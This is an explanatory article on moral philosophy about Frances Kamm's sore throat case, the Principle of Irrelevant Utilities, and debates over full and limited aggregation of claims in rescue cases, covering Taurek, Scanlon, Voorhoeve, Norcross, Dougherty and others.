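# Kamm's Sore Throat Case and the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities

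## Two lives and one sore throat: Kamm's case and principle

The sore throat case is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about whom to rescue when nobody can rescue everyone. The American philosopher Frances Kamm published it in 1993 in the first volume of *Morality, Mortality*, a study of death and whom to save from it. Philosophers also cite the book as 1998, the date of the paperback. In the case, a rescuer can save A's life or B's, but not both, and "alongside B is C who has a sore throat" (Kamm, quoted in Hart, *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, 2022). The drug that would save B would also cure C, who is in no danger. Should the rescuer therefore save B?

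Kamm argues that C's sore throat should not count in favor of saving B. A and B should have equal chances, so the rescuer should flip a coin, and C gets the cure only if B wins. Philosophers have discussed this verdict for three decades because it is hard to build a theory that supports it and also yields sensible results when the harms are larger or more numerous.

A claim is a person's moral call on a rescuer's help, and the more the person stands to lose, the stronger the claim. A and B have equally strong claims, and C has a very weak one. Aggregation means adding up different people's claims to decide whom to help. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats* (2025), call two groups of claims tied when neither outweighs the other. An extra claim is a tie-breaker if adding it to one of the tied groups justifies choosing that group. They assume that fairness requires a random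 choice in a tie, since people with equally strong claims should have equal chances of getting what they need. The coin stands for any method that gives equal chances. In these terms, Kamm holds that the claims of A and B tie and that C's sore throat is not a tie-breaker.

### The principle

Kamm generalises the verdict into the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, according to which some goods are too small to affect a choice when much more is at stake for others. "Utility" here means a benefit of any kind. In later work the principle is called the "Principle of Irrelevant Goods".

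Farrell's *Utilidades irrelevantes* retells another of Kamm's examples, in which nobody can stop a runaway train but someone can steer it towards either of two men, Juan and Pedro. The train will kill whichever man it hits and then derail, in a ditch if it hits Juan or in a bed of beautiful flowers that give pleasure to many people if it hits Pedro. Steering towards Juan would preserve the flowers and so produce more good overall, but Kamm thinks it wrong to decide against Juan on that ground. In the sore throat case, the smaller benefit goes to a person, C, whose pain is real, so its irrelevance cannot be explained by saying that flowers are not human and that it is indecent to think of plants while lives are at stake.

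A good is irrelevant in this sense only relative to something else. If both branches of the track were empty, the flowers would be a good reason to steer for the ditch. Farrell also explains that Kamm calls such goods "irrelevant" rather than "insufficient" because an insufficient good could become sufficient in larger quantities, which Kamm means to rule out. He warns that his account simplifies a richer theory, in which utility plays different parts under five separate principles, and that it is unclear how far Kamm finally accepts irrelevant utilities. In her chapter on the subject, Kamm (*Are There Irrelevant Utilities?*, 1998) argues that a rescuer should not always disregard the additional good that comes from helping one side.

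### Why A and B are not interchangeable

Somebody who cared only about producing the best outcome would find the sore throat case easy. There are three outcomes to compare:

- X: A lives, B dies, and C keeps the sore throat.
- Y: B lives, A dies, and C keeps the sore throat.
- Z: B lives, A dies, and C's throat gets better.

X and Y are equally good, since one person dies in each and the two people at risk would lose equally much by dying. Z is better than Y, because it is better for C and worse for nobody. So Z is better than X, and the rescuer should save B.

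Kamm set out an argument of this form about deaths. As Brooks reports in *Saving the Greatest Number* (2002), she argued that A's death alone is as bad as B's alone, and that the deaths of B and C together are worse than B's alone, so the deaths of B and C are worse than A's. The logic doesn't depend on how much C stands to lose, so anyone who accepts it when C would die has to accept it when C would only have a sore throat. Brooks objects to a version of the argument on the ground that the rescuer cannot choose Y, since saving B also saves C. But an outcome can be used for comparison even if the rescuer cannot choose it. The better question is whether the best outcome determines what the rescuer ought to do.

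Kamm objects to the first step, which puts B's survival in the place of A's as though nothing had changed. Nothing has changed from an onlooker's perspective, but A now dies. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness* (2015), Kamm argues that we can see why fairness could call for equal chances only if we take seriously each person's own perspective, from which it matters a great deal who survives. If only outcomes mattered, the rescuer would have no reason to flip a coin even without C, and could just as well pick A on a whim. So anyone who thinks the rescuer owes A and B a coin flip has already taken each one's perspective into account, and can then ask whether a slightly better outcome is worth taking away one person's half chance of living.

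Kamm calls this mixture of subjective and objective viewpoints in deciding which extra goods to consider "sobjectivity". The subjective part is looking at the choice from each person's position to see what that person would gain or lose. The objective part is that the rescuer must judge, as a disinterested third party, which of those gains and losses bear on the choice. From A's position, the choice is between living and dying. A third party who keeps that in mind can admit that C's relief is a good thing and still find it inappropriate as the reason for A's death.

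Kamm also distinguishes extra goods that would go to the people whose lives are at stake from extra goods that would go to others. C's cure is of the second kind. If the drug cured B's own sore throat instead, the extra good would go to one of the two people whose lives are at stake. To explain why it should not count, we would then need to consider how A and B each value their survival.

The approach leaves a good deal to judgment. USC Gould's *Questions for Frances Kamm* (2006), a list of queries from a law and philosophy seminar, raises the worry that a rescuer who looks through other people's eyes must presumably ignore their unreasonable preferences. The rescuer's decision might then depend mostly on the grounds for calling a preference unreasonable. This seems right, as far as it goes. Sobjectivity explains why A's loss still matters when the totals are added up, but it does not by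 itself determine how small a good must be before the rescuer may set it aside.

### When C is dying too

Now suppose that C will die unless the rescuer chooses B's side, so the choice is between saving one person and saving two. Most people would save the two. John Taurek, in a famous 1977 article, would still flip a coin. According to Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, Taurek's reason is that treating everyone with equal concern and respect requires giving each person an equal and positive chance, and a rule of saving the greater number leaves A with no chance.

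Kamm and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon answer Taurek without adding up lives. If a rescuer can save either A or B, the rescuer should flip a coin. Now suppose C is also dying and can be saved along with B. If the rescuer still flips a coin, C's presence has made no difference. C can object to this, because B's presence was enough to balance A's, and C's life matters as much as either of theirs. The rescuer should instead match B's claim against A's and let C's unmatched claim decide. The sore throat verdict comes from the same part of the book, and it holds that an extra sore throat, unlike an extra death, does not break the tie.

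Otsuka objects, as Brooks reports, that C's claim tips the balance only in combination with B's, so the argument appeals to the claim of a group after all. Kamm returned to this criticism in *Aggregation and Two Moral Methods* (2005), examining what it means to balance claims and to break ties. Another reply is that the rescuer could hold a weighted lottery instead of tossing a coin or saving the two outright, giving A one chance in three and the pair two in three. C's arrival would then change the odds, as Adams points out in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* (2020), so C could not complain of making no difference. Scanlon accepts this but answers, in a passage Doggett quotes in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (2009), that a strong reason to save C is a reason to save C, and that once the rescuer has fully considered A there is no reason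 "to reshuffle the moral deck".

Adams raises a difficulty specific to weighted lotteries with the case of John, a rescuer who keeps noticing more people. John sees one person on one rock and two on another, holds a lottery at odds of one to two, and the single person wins. He then spots a third person on the second rock, holds a new lottery at one to three, and the three win. Finally he spots one more person on each rock, which makes two against four. This is the same ratio as in the first lottery, so that result ought to stand, and John must turn back to the first rock. One newcomer on each side has reversed his duty, though the newcomers' claims are equal. A defender can avoid this problem by requiring a new draw whenever the facts change, so the objection counts more against one way of running the lottery than against the idea itself.

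Doggett goes further and denies that C makes no difference even under Taurek's coin. With C present, the rescuer may save C, and must save C if he saves B. Kamm's own view also has the feature she complains of. If one more dying person were added to each side of the original pair, she would still want a coin flip, yet nobody would infer that the two added people count for nothing. Doggett compares the point with one in Otsuka's *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals* (2006).

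C could make the same complaint with only a sore throat as when dying, namely that the rescuer flips the same coin as if C were not there. If that were enough to condemn a procedure, it would condemn Kamm's verdict, so the argument for saving two must rest on a narrower condition. On Doggett's reading, the condition is that like persons should make like differences. A dying C is like A and B, and so can demand the same power to alter the decision that each of them has. C with a sore throat cannot demand this, because C has less at stake than they do. Kamm's rescuer also does not treat C as absent, since C gets the cure if B wins the toss.

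This defence shows that Kamm is not being inconsistent, but it does not show that her verdict is correct. Although C is not entitled to demand the same influence as B, it may still be that C should have a little.

### The case for saving B

Curing C's sore throat is a real good. Since A and B have equal claims and the rescuer has no other reason to prefer either, it is the only consideration left. Flipping a coin and choosing B outright each save exactly one life, but choosing B always cures C, while the coin does so only about half the time. The coin gives A a half chance of living that choosing B would not, but it takes that half chance from B, who would otherwise be certain to live. On this reckoning, flipping the coin loses half a cure on average and gains nothing in return.

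Farrell says almost everyone agrees that a sore throat cannot outweigh a life, but argues that this does not support the much bolder thesis that a sore throat cannot count in choosing between two lives. According to Hart, some philosophers who otherwise limit aggregation are willing to treat the sore throat as a tiebreaker, and some people may not share Kamm's intuition.

Supporters of the coin toss ask their opponents to consider still smaller goods. Hart finds it clear that neither a speck of dust in an eye nor a fleeting itch should decide between two lives, yet the argument for saving B works just as well for an itch. Consistent defenders of that argument accept that an itch should decide. The two sides disagree about what the coin is for. If it is only a way to choose when there is no reason to favour either person, then any reason, however slight, makes it unnecessary. If the rescuer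 owes A an equal chance, then the rescuer needs a good enough reason to withhold it, and Bourguignon and Mossé base their explanation of Kamm's verdict on this idea. Farrell grants that Kamm's position is at least coherent. If utility were the only value, no utility could be ignored, but Kamm recognises fairness as a separate value that can sometimes outweigh utility.

Farrell also describes a compromise similar to a weighted lottery, and notes that the philosopher John Broome proposed such a system for sharing food among needy people. In Farrell's illustration, the rescuer gives each life 49 units of value and the relief of the sore throat 2, then rolls a hundred-sided die with 51 faces for B and 49 for A. C's pain affects the odds, but A keeps a serious chance of being saved. These numbers overstate the value of relieving a sore throat, though, by making it about a twenty-fifth of the value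 of a life. With any believable figure, A's chance would be almost the same as in Kamm's coin toss, so for a single sore throat the compromise would differ from her view mainly in principle.

### Doctors, janitors and disabilities

Kamm has continued to use the idea of irrelevant goods in medical ethics, applying it to large goods as well as small ones. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, Kamm imagines a doctor and a janitor who both need a scarce drug to live. The doctor, if saved, will save someone else from another illness. Giving the doctor the drug would therefore save two people rather than one, but Kamm thinks this need not be reason enough to deny the doctor and the janitor equal chances. The example goes back to *Morality, Mortality*. In an interview with the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality* (2009), Kamm discusses a version in which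 the doctor would go on to save five people.

The explanation for the sore throat case cannot apply here, because five lives are not trivial. Kamm suggests instead that the reason is that the five need the doctor, not the organ or drug that the rescuer is handing out. She tests this with a variation in which a rescuer with several organs is too weak to cross a river. One organ could save either of two people on the near side, and five people on the far side need the rest. If only one of the two would be strong enough afterwards to carry the organs across, Kamm thinks the rescuer may choose that person, because this ability helps to distribute the rescuer's own resource. Voorhoeve proposes that people ignore what a doctor will do later merely because in real life they seldom know it. Kamm replies that she still sees a difference between the two cases when she stipulates that the doctor is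 going straight into surgery.

The question also arises when health services must choose between disabled and nondisabled patients. Cost-effectiveness analysis, which ranks treatments by the health benefit they produce per dollar, seems to favour saving a nondisabled person over someone with an incurable disability, other things equal. The philosopher Peter Singer defends that conclusion. Kamm responds with a case in which two patients need the same treatment for pneumonia and one of them is missing a finger. A missing finger is a reason to repair a hand if possible, but she thinks it should not affect who lives, given what each patient stands to lose and how much each wants to be the one who survives. The same fact can be a reason in one setting and irrelevant in another, which Kamm calls "contextual interaction".

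Kamm thinks larger differences might matter. If two people with paraplegia need a heart drug, and it would also cure the paraplegia in one of them, she thinks it might be right to choose that patient. She does not infer that it would be fair to prefer someone who was never paralysed, because the drug would not have produced that person's better condition. Nor would she let the decision depend on the drug's restoring movement to one patient's paralysed finger. The seminar's *Questions for Frances Kamm* quotes her test for such decisions, which is that the rescuer must be able to show those facing death that "the additional good is worth depriving them of an equal chance at life". The seminar doubted that her verdict on paraplegia passes this test. The rejected patient could say that the supposed good is only the absence of a harm to him, which he would gladly bear in order to live.

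Kamm explored the idea that a person whose only alternative to death is life with some small defect may want that life as strongly as anyone wants a life without it, so the defect should not count against him. If the defect is a sore throat, he prefers life without it to life with it, yet prefers each to death equally strongly. The seminar also objected that these preferences are intransitive, and asked why that does not make them unreasonable. Strictly, the ranking is consistent, with healthy life first, life with a sore throat second and death last. The problem is with the strengths of the preferences, because if strengths add up, he must prefer healthy life to death slightly more strongly than he prefers life with a sore throat to death. Kamm could concede this difference and hold that it is too slight to matter to a rescuer, but she would then be restating the principle without explaining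 it.

In a later article, *Allocation of scarce resources, disability, and parity*, Kamm (2023) connects parity of value with the irrelevance of some goods when one compares different people. This offers another way to deny that a small improvement must settle a choice. Philosophers call two things on a par when neither is better and yet they are not exactly equal, so that a slight improvement to one need not make it better than the other. Two very different careers may be on a par, in which case a few dollars more in one would not settle which to choose. If A's survival and B's were on a par, the three-step argument for saving B would fail, because Z could be better than Y without being better than X.

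Yet A and B would lose the same by dying, and by that measure their survival looks exactly equal in value. Kamm therefore introduces the notion of moral parity, which does not depend on value. People who are moral equals are not substitutable for one another, even when they are not on a par in terms of value. This restates the original thought about A and B, and it still needs the earlier argument that each of them cares who survives. In a 2024 *Response to commentary* on the article, Kamm considers whether a difference that may properly decide between two people is still relevant when acting on it would change other people's chances of rescue, a complication that is not visible in two-person cases.

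## One life against any number of minor pains

Kamm's verdict on a single sore throat doesn't settle whether a great many sore throats could outweigh a life. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person's life or cure the sore throats of a million, or a billion, otherwise healthy people. Full aggregation is the view that every claim counts and enough small claims can outweigh any large one, so some number of sore throats would justify letting the person die. Limited aggregation is the view that a rescuer may add up claims against a stronger claim only if they are close enough to it in strength. Limited aggregation needs its own argument, because someone could let a sore throat decide between two equal claims and still hold that no number of sore throats outweighs a life.

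### Jones in the transmitter room

The best-known case against full aggregation comes from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes it. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where electrical equipment has fallen and pinned his arm. It has mashed his hand and keeps giving him very painful shocks. To free him, someone must switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, interrupting a World Cup match that has a large audience and an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

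A commenter on Bertram's post objected that Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, and this difference may explain part of the intuition. An example with headaches avoids that complication because headaches are also harms, and most people still would not let someone die to cure them.

Scanlon allows numbers to matter in some cases. In a passage that Tomlin quotes in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), Scanlon asks whether the lesser harm is serious enough to be morally "relevant" to the greater one. If it is, a rescuer should consider how many people would suffer each harm; otherwise, the rescuer should always prevent the greater harm. A large enough number of people facing paralysis might therefore take priority over one person facing death, but no number of people with mild headaches could.

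This test is hard to fit into Scanlon's own moral theory. Under his contractualism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, people can object to a principle only on their own behalf. A viewer can complain about missing fifteen minutes of football, but not about the millions of others who miss it too. So Jones comes first, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

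Comparing complaints one by one also gives implausible results when the lesser harms are serious. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, imagines one person in mortal danger and a billion others who will be paralysed without help. The dying person still has the strongest single complaint, so this method favours saving that person and leaving the billion paralysed. Kamm and Scanlon's argument for saving two lives rather than one doesn't help here, because it begins by matching equal claims, and nobody facing paralysis has a claim equal to the dying person's.

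Scanlon therefore lets relevant claims add up, but as Kelleher points out, he does not explain what makes a claim relevant. He suggests only that ignoring a relevant claim would deny its holder "proper consideration". Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him "least satisfactory".

Derek Parfit thought that comparing complaints one by one is a mistake even when it gives the right answer. Suppose Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each. Most people would spare Blue, which Parfit attributes to her being so much worse off than the others. To separate how badly off she is from how much she would benefit, he then supposes that everyone faces 100 days, and that we can either spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days. Comparing complaints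 still favours treating Blue alone, which Parfit calls clearly false. Kamm describes a similar choice between patients who all have the same disability. We can either cure one completely or improve each of the others by a barely perceptible amount, and she thinks it would not be unreasonable to cure the one. Being spared 10 days of pain is a much larger benefit than a barely perceptible improvement, so both verdicts could be right. The size of each person's benefit therefore seems to matter even when nobody starts out worse off.

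### A duty to bear a sore throat

Kamm's reason for the limit in her book *Bioethical Prescriptions* (2014) is that anyone who is otherwise fine has a duty to suffer a loss as small as a sore throat to save another person's life. No number of sore throats can therefore add up to a reason for letting someone die. Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, interprets this as an appeal to unanimity. People may give their own interests extra weight, up to a point, but even someone who gives them the most weight allowed must put a stranger's life before their own sore throat. If the rescuer takes up each person's position in turn and compares that person's loss with the dying person's, everyone would agree that the dying person should be helped.

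Kamm makes a related point about people who are not especially kind. Each of them has a mild headache and would give up the price of an aspirin, but no more, to save someone with appendicitis. They would presumably not take the money back if they learned that many others had done the same and that all their headaches added up to an enormous total. Kamm thinks it would be "a bizarre mistake of reason" to treat that total as one person's very large loss.

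A defender of full aggregation can resist this argument. Someone who endures a sore throat alone to save a life bears a small burden for a whole life. If a billion people must all endure one to save the same person, each bears the same burden for a billionth of a life, and it is less obvious that they have a duty to bear it. Kamm can reply that each of them should still compare a sore throat with death, because death is what the other person faces. But this reply works only if we should compare people one at a time, which the defender of full aggregation denies.

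### Which claims count

The duty to bear a sore throat covers only trivial losses. A fuller theory also has to say when larger losses may add up. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his answer Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five parts:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A person's claim is stronger the more that person would gain from help, and the worse off that person would be without it.
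4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Without the requirement of relevance, this view would be a form of full aggregation. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, therefore proposes a test of relevance. We imagine that we have the weaker claim and that we care as much about ourselves, and as little about strangers, as morality permits. The claim is relevant if we could then put it before the strongest competing claim.

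Suppose someone is about to become paraplegic and can either prevent it or cure a stranger's fatal illness. Nobody else can help, and neither person is to blame for the danger. Voorhoeve thinks this person may choose to keep the use of his legs, though saving the stranger would be admirable. His claim is therefore relevant to a life, and enough claims like it can outweigh one. Someone with a headache may not cure it instead of saving the stranger, so no number of headaches can outweigh a life.

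Voorhoeve defends drawing the line here by asking us to imagine being each person in turn. When one person faces paraplegia and the other faces death, we can sympathise with each one's wish to be helped first. Their claims therefore conflict, and adding up the claims on each side is a reasonable way to settle the matter. There is no such conflict between a person with a headache and a person facing death, because both should want the rescuer to save the life.

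Voorhoeve also cites an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% would save a young adult's life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches lasting a day, but would give priority to preventing paraplegia if enough people faced it. Another 31% would save the life in both cases, and only 4% would give priority to either harm if enough people faced it. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is unrepresentative, probably even of philosophers, since people interested in the question were more likely to answer.

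### The dispute over lost arms

If people need not give up an arm to save a stranger's life, Voorhoeve's test implies that enough lost arms outweigh a life. Voorhoeve thinks Kamm should accept this, and finds passages in which she comes close. She writes that in large-scale decisions, such as which disease to research, it might be permissible to add up withered arms and weigh them against a few people's loss of ten years of life. But in an earlier book, *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she argues that even 10,000 people's claims to a cure for paraplegia cannot together outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death. Voorhoeve calls it absurd that Britain's National Health Service or the Gates Foundation would have to save the one person rather than cure the 10,000.

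Kamm (2015), in a reply also titled *Bioethical Prescriptions*, says that she had already considered and rejected Voorhoeve's principle in *Morality, Mortality*, where she called it "Sobjectivity 2". Some losses, such as the loss of several fingers, are so great that no one has a duty to suffer them to save a stranger's life. But she argues that an impartial distributor should not weigh the loss of those fingers as the person who would lose them does.

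*Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness* illustrates the distinction with a drug that could save either your one leg or both of someone else's. You need not give the drug up if you own it. If it is public property, however, Kamm thinks an impartial distributor should give it to the person who would otherwise lose two legs, because your permission to favour yourself does not extend to the distributor.

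Voorhoeve could agree about the legs, since he also thinks the distributor should satisfy the stronger claim when only two people are involved. On his view, the permission matters only in deciding which claims may be added up when there are more people. Kamm's objection still has some force, because Voorhoeve must explain why a permission that the distributor does not have should determine what the distributor counts. He answers that an impartial distributor should take each person's point of view seriously, including the partiality that morality allows. Kamm also has something to explain. If fingers are too much to demand but too little to add up against a life, she needs some reason other than the duty to bear small losses for why they do not add up.

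### How headaches might outweigh a life

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends full aggregation on behalf of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its outcome is. He argues that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent enough minor headaches. In a version without killing, Fred is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for a town's outbreak of hour-long headaches when he passes a drowning baby. Norcross holds that Fred could leave the baby and catch the train if there were enough headaches.

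The argument proceeds by small steps. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but it would be worse for billions of people to have headaches than for one person to sprain an ankle. Likewise, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle. Norcross thinks we can continue up to some terrible mutilation, and that enough such mutilations would be worse than a death. If each step is right and "worse than" is transitive (if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C), some number of headaches is worse than a death.

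Tomlin illustrates the structure with numbers. Suppose that preventing 10 severe impairments outweighs preventing 1 death, and that preventing 10 mild impairments outweighs preventing 1 severe one, so preventing 100 mild impairments outweighs preventing 10 severe ones. Suppose also that a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to death. The table shows what three views recommend, including the view that the strongest individual claim always wins.

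| Choice | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation | Strongest claim wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 10 severe impairments | Help the 10 | Help the 10 | Save the life |
| 10 severe or 100 mild impairments | Help the 100 | Help the 100 | Help the 10 |
| 1 death or 100 mild impairments | Help the 100 | Save the life | Save the life |

Full aggregation is consistent, but its defenders must let someone die to prevent 100 mild impairments and, if the chain continues, to prevent some number of headaches. Those who always satisfy the strongest claim avoid this result but must reject the chain at its first step. Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

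Supporters of limited aggregation accept the first two trades and refuse the third, so their choices form a cycle. How bad this is depends on what they are ranking. If they say each outcome is better than the one before, they must deny that "better than" is transitive, which Norcross thinks far less believable than his conclusion about headaches. Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve make claims about whom to save, and Tomlin argues that we should not expect these to be transitive. Even a utilitarian's choices can be cyclic. Suppose giving some good to A would please onlookers most, then B, then C, but C would be especially miserable about losing to A. A utilitarian might then have to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing among three groups at once raises further difficulties.

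Limited aggregation has another drawback. If we list harms from death down to a headache in very small steps, somewhere there will be two almost identical harms, one of which can outweigh a death in large enough numbers while the other cannot in any number. Voorhoeve's test places this point where people stop being permitted to put themselves first, but the two harms are still treated just as differently.

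Norcross's opponents rely heavily on the intuition that headaches could never outweigh a death, and that intuition may be unreliable for very large numbers. Norcross discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who compares two years of torture with a hangnail that lasts for an immensely long life. The torture seems obviously worse, but Norcross calculates that the life would have to last about 32 million years, so two years of it would be equivalent to 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. This example concerns a single person, who gets the benefit as well as the burden, so even if Norcross is right about it, he has not shown that preventing many people's headaches can justify someone else's death.

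### Speed limits

Norcross also argues that most people already accept deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be longer journeys. Few people think the government is morally obliged to impose such a limit. For anyone who does, the same question arises about a limit of 40 or 30, or a ban on private cars.

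He considers several differences between this case and the headaches and finds none that justifies treating them differently. We do not know who will die because of faster driving, but a governor who bombs the few survivors of a disaster, killing them all, does no less wrong than one who first lists their names. Drivers accept the risks of the road, but children and pedestrians also die, as do people who never go near a car but breathe polluted air. It is not quite certain that a higher limit will cause deaths, but most people would object just as much to preventing the headaches if the victim had to play Russian roulette with 999 of 1,000 chambers loaded. If the difference is that raising a speed limit does not kill anyone deliberately, then Fred should be allowed to leave the baby.

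The comparison is least convincing when several of these differences are combined. Faster driving gives most people a small benefit in exchange for a tiny risk, while the drowning baby faces certain death and gains nothing. Norcross replies that nobody would accept killing a headache sufferer just because he had first been cured of his headache. But that victim still faces certain death, so a supporter of limited aggregation could say that people may run small risks for their own benefit, but that we may not abandon someone who will otherwise die.

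### Small risks, many times over

Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that these two ideas are inconsistent. Suppose a million people each take a headache cure that carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. The chance that nobody dies is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one person dies is about 63%. With five million people, it is over 99%. If each person may take the cure, we seem to have permitted a policy that sacrifices a life to cure many headaches.

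In Dougherty's own example, a rescuer has two antidotes for a poisoned stranger who will otherwise have a headache and then die. One is certain to save his life but will not help his headache. The other will cure the headache and save his life, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it does nothing. Dougherty argues that if the rescuer may use the riskier antidote once, they may use it for any number of strangers, because the risk to each is the same no matter how many came before. Over a long enough series, it is practically certain that about one stranger in every billion will die and the rest will be free of their headaches. Dougherty adds that if it is wrong to bring about a result, it is wrong to make it nearly certain. It follows that either the rescuer may not use the riskier antidote even once, or it is permissible to cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save a life.

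Parfit would probably have objected to the repetition, since he thought we may ignore a tiny chance once but not very many times. Dougherty compares this to worrying that you left the gas on. Whether you should go back today depends on today's risk, not on how often you ignored the same worry last month. He does not say which intuition we should abandon. If we abandoned the one about small risks, we would have to stop giving people lifts to the airport, eating sushi and kissing.

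Kamm thinks we can keep both. She agrees that people may take aspirin for a headache even if, in a large enough population, someone is certain to die from it. By the time that person is dying, nothing can be done for him. It does not follow that we may cure headaches instead of helping someone who can still be saved. The rescuer who hands out the riskier antidote never turns away a person known to be beyond its help, whereas Fred leaves a baby he knows will drown. This difference gives Kamm a reason to reject Dougherty's last step. On her view, the number of deaths matters, but so does whether anyone facing certain death can still be saved when we choose.

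Dougherty has a harder case for Kamm. A roulette wheel will distribute vials at random to a billion poisoned people. The rescuer can make a billion vials that save lives but leave the headaches, or one fewer vial of a mixture that cures both the poisoning and the headaches. Dougherty thinks the second choice is clearly wrong, although each person's risk is only one in a billion and no particular person is certain to die when the rescuer makes the vials. Kamm's distinction does not seem to rule out that choice. She might add that people who take aspirin choose the risk for themselves, but the strangers who receive the riskier antidote do not choose it either.

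Kelleher raises the opposite problem, in which giving priority to the person in greatest danger leads to more deaths. On an island of 300,000,001 people, one person is dying of a disease. A rescuer can use all the available medicine to cure that person, or divide it among the other 300 million and reduce each one's chance of dying from the disease by one in ten million. Dividing it would prevent about 30 deaths. Kelleher thinks dividing it is permissible and perhaps required, although each islander would value the reduction no more than the cure of a short headache. Kamm discusses a similar choice between treating AIDS patients and preventing future infections. She says that on at least one view it is fairer to treat those who will otherwise certainly die, even if more people die overall.

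If Kelleher is right about the island, very weak claims can outweigh a very strong one. To keep headaches from outweighing a life, he proposes that in rescue cases we compare the goods a rescuer can bring about instead of people's claims. Preventing thirty deaths is then relevant to preventing one, even if nobody could have said in advance who would die, while preventing headaches is not, however many there are. Kelleher admits that many non-consequentialists will dislike this proposal, because the limit on aggregation would no longer rest on what each person is entitled to claim.

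## Two lives and a hundred lost hands: which harms may break a tie

Some harms seem too small to outweigh a life, however many people suffer them, yet too serious to ignore when a rescuer must choose between two lives. Losing a hand may be one of them. Many people would save one life rather than any number of hands. But if a rescuer can save only one of two dying people, and saving one in particular would also keep a hundred others from each losing a hand, it seems strange to ignore the hundred and flip a coin.

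Hart compares harms of this kind with Kamm's original case. The table shows what the members of each group will suffer if nobody helps them.

| Case | First group | Second group | Hart's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | 1 death | 1 death and 1 sore throat | Flip a coin |
| Two lives and hands | 1 death | 1 death and 100 lost hands | Save the second group |
| One life or hands | 1 death | 100 lost hands | Save the first group |

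Hart assumes that losing a hand is slightly too small a harm for any number of such losses to outweigh a death, and tells readers who disagree to substitute the worst harm they would still say this about. Someone who agrees with Voorhoeve that enough lost arms outweigh a life might substitute lost fingers. Bourguignon and Mossé report that Kamm reached similar verdicts in 2005 about paralysis in one leg. She would save a life rather than prevent any number of such paralyses, but she thinks preventing one could break a tie between two deaths.

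To test the verdict on two lives and hands, Hart imagines a doctor who must send limited resources to one of two wards. Ward A has a dying man, and Ward B has a hundred patients who will each lose a hand. The doctor chooses Ward A. Just before the resources go out, a dying woman arrives in Ward B, and the doctor could save her along with the hundred. Hart thinks the doctor should now choose Ward B. This is hard on the man, who goes from certain rescue to no chance. But even a coin toss would halve his chance, and the hundred patients had narrowly failed to count against him before the woman arrived.

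### Global and local relevance

Victor Tadros, in *Localized Restricted Aggregation* (2019), distinguished two ways of deciding whether a weak claim counts. Under global relevance, a claim counts only if it is close enough to the strongest claim it competes with. Voorhoeve's Aggregate Relevant Claims works this way. Under local relevance, the rescuer compares claims one by one, so a weak claim can still count once other claims have matched the stronger ones. Claims match when they balance each other, and the rescuer then sets them aside. Van Gils points out in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (2019) that matching claims do not cancel each other, because if two equal claims did, nobody would have a claim to be saved.

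On both views, we should save the one life rather than the hundred hands, because a person's claim to keep a hand is too weak to compete with another person's claim to be saved from death. The views disagree about the other two cases, and Hart argues that each view gives the wrong answer in one of them.

Global relevance gives Kamm's verdict on the sore throat. C's claim is far weaker than A's, so it drops out and the rescuer flips a coin. But the hundred hands drop out for the same reason, and the rescuer flips a coin there too. Local relevance handles the hands better. Once the two deaths are matched, the hands have nothing to outweigh, so they break the tie. But by the same reasoning, a sore throat breaks the tie too. Tadros noticed this and said it seems wrong.

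### Accepting the result or repairing the view

Aart van Gils and Patrick Tomlin, who developed a detailed version of local relevance in *Relevance Rides Again?*, are willing to let the sore throat settle the choice. They think that if their view must have an unwelcome result, this one is "the smallest caliber bullet" to bite (quoted in Hart).

In his thesis, van Gils gives a further reason to accept that a sore throat can break a tie, based on claims that do not match exactly. Some health systems measure losses in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with state of health. If one person stands to lose 50 such years and three others 20 each, two and a half of the smaller claims balance the larger one, leaving half a claim. The rescuer must then decide whether weaker claims on the one person's side count only if they are close in strength to a full claim of 20 years, or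 whether being close to the remaining half is enough. Van Gils prefers the half, since that is all they compete with. But the remainder could be as small as a thousandth of a serious claim, and then a sore throat might tip the balance. If it can, it is less odd that a sore throat can also break an exact tie.

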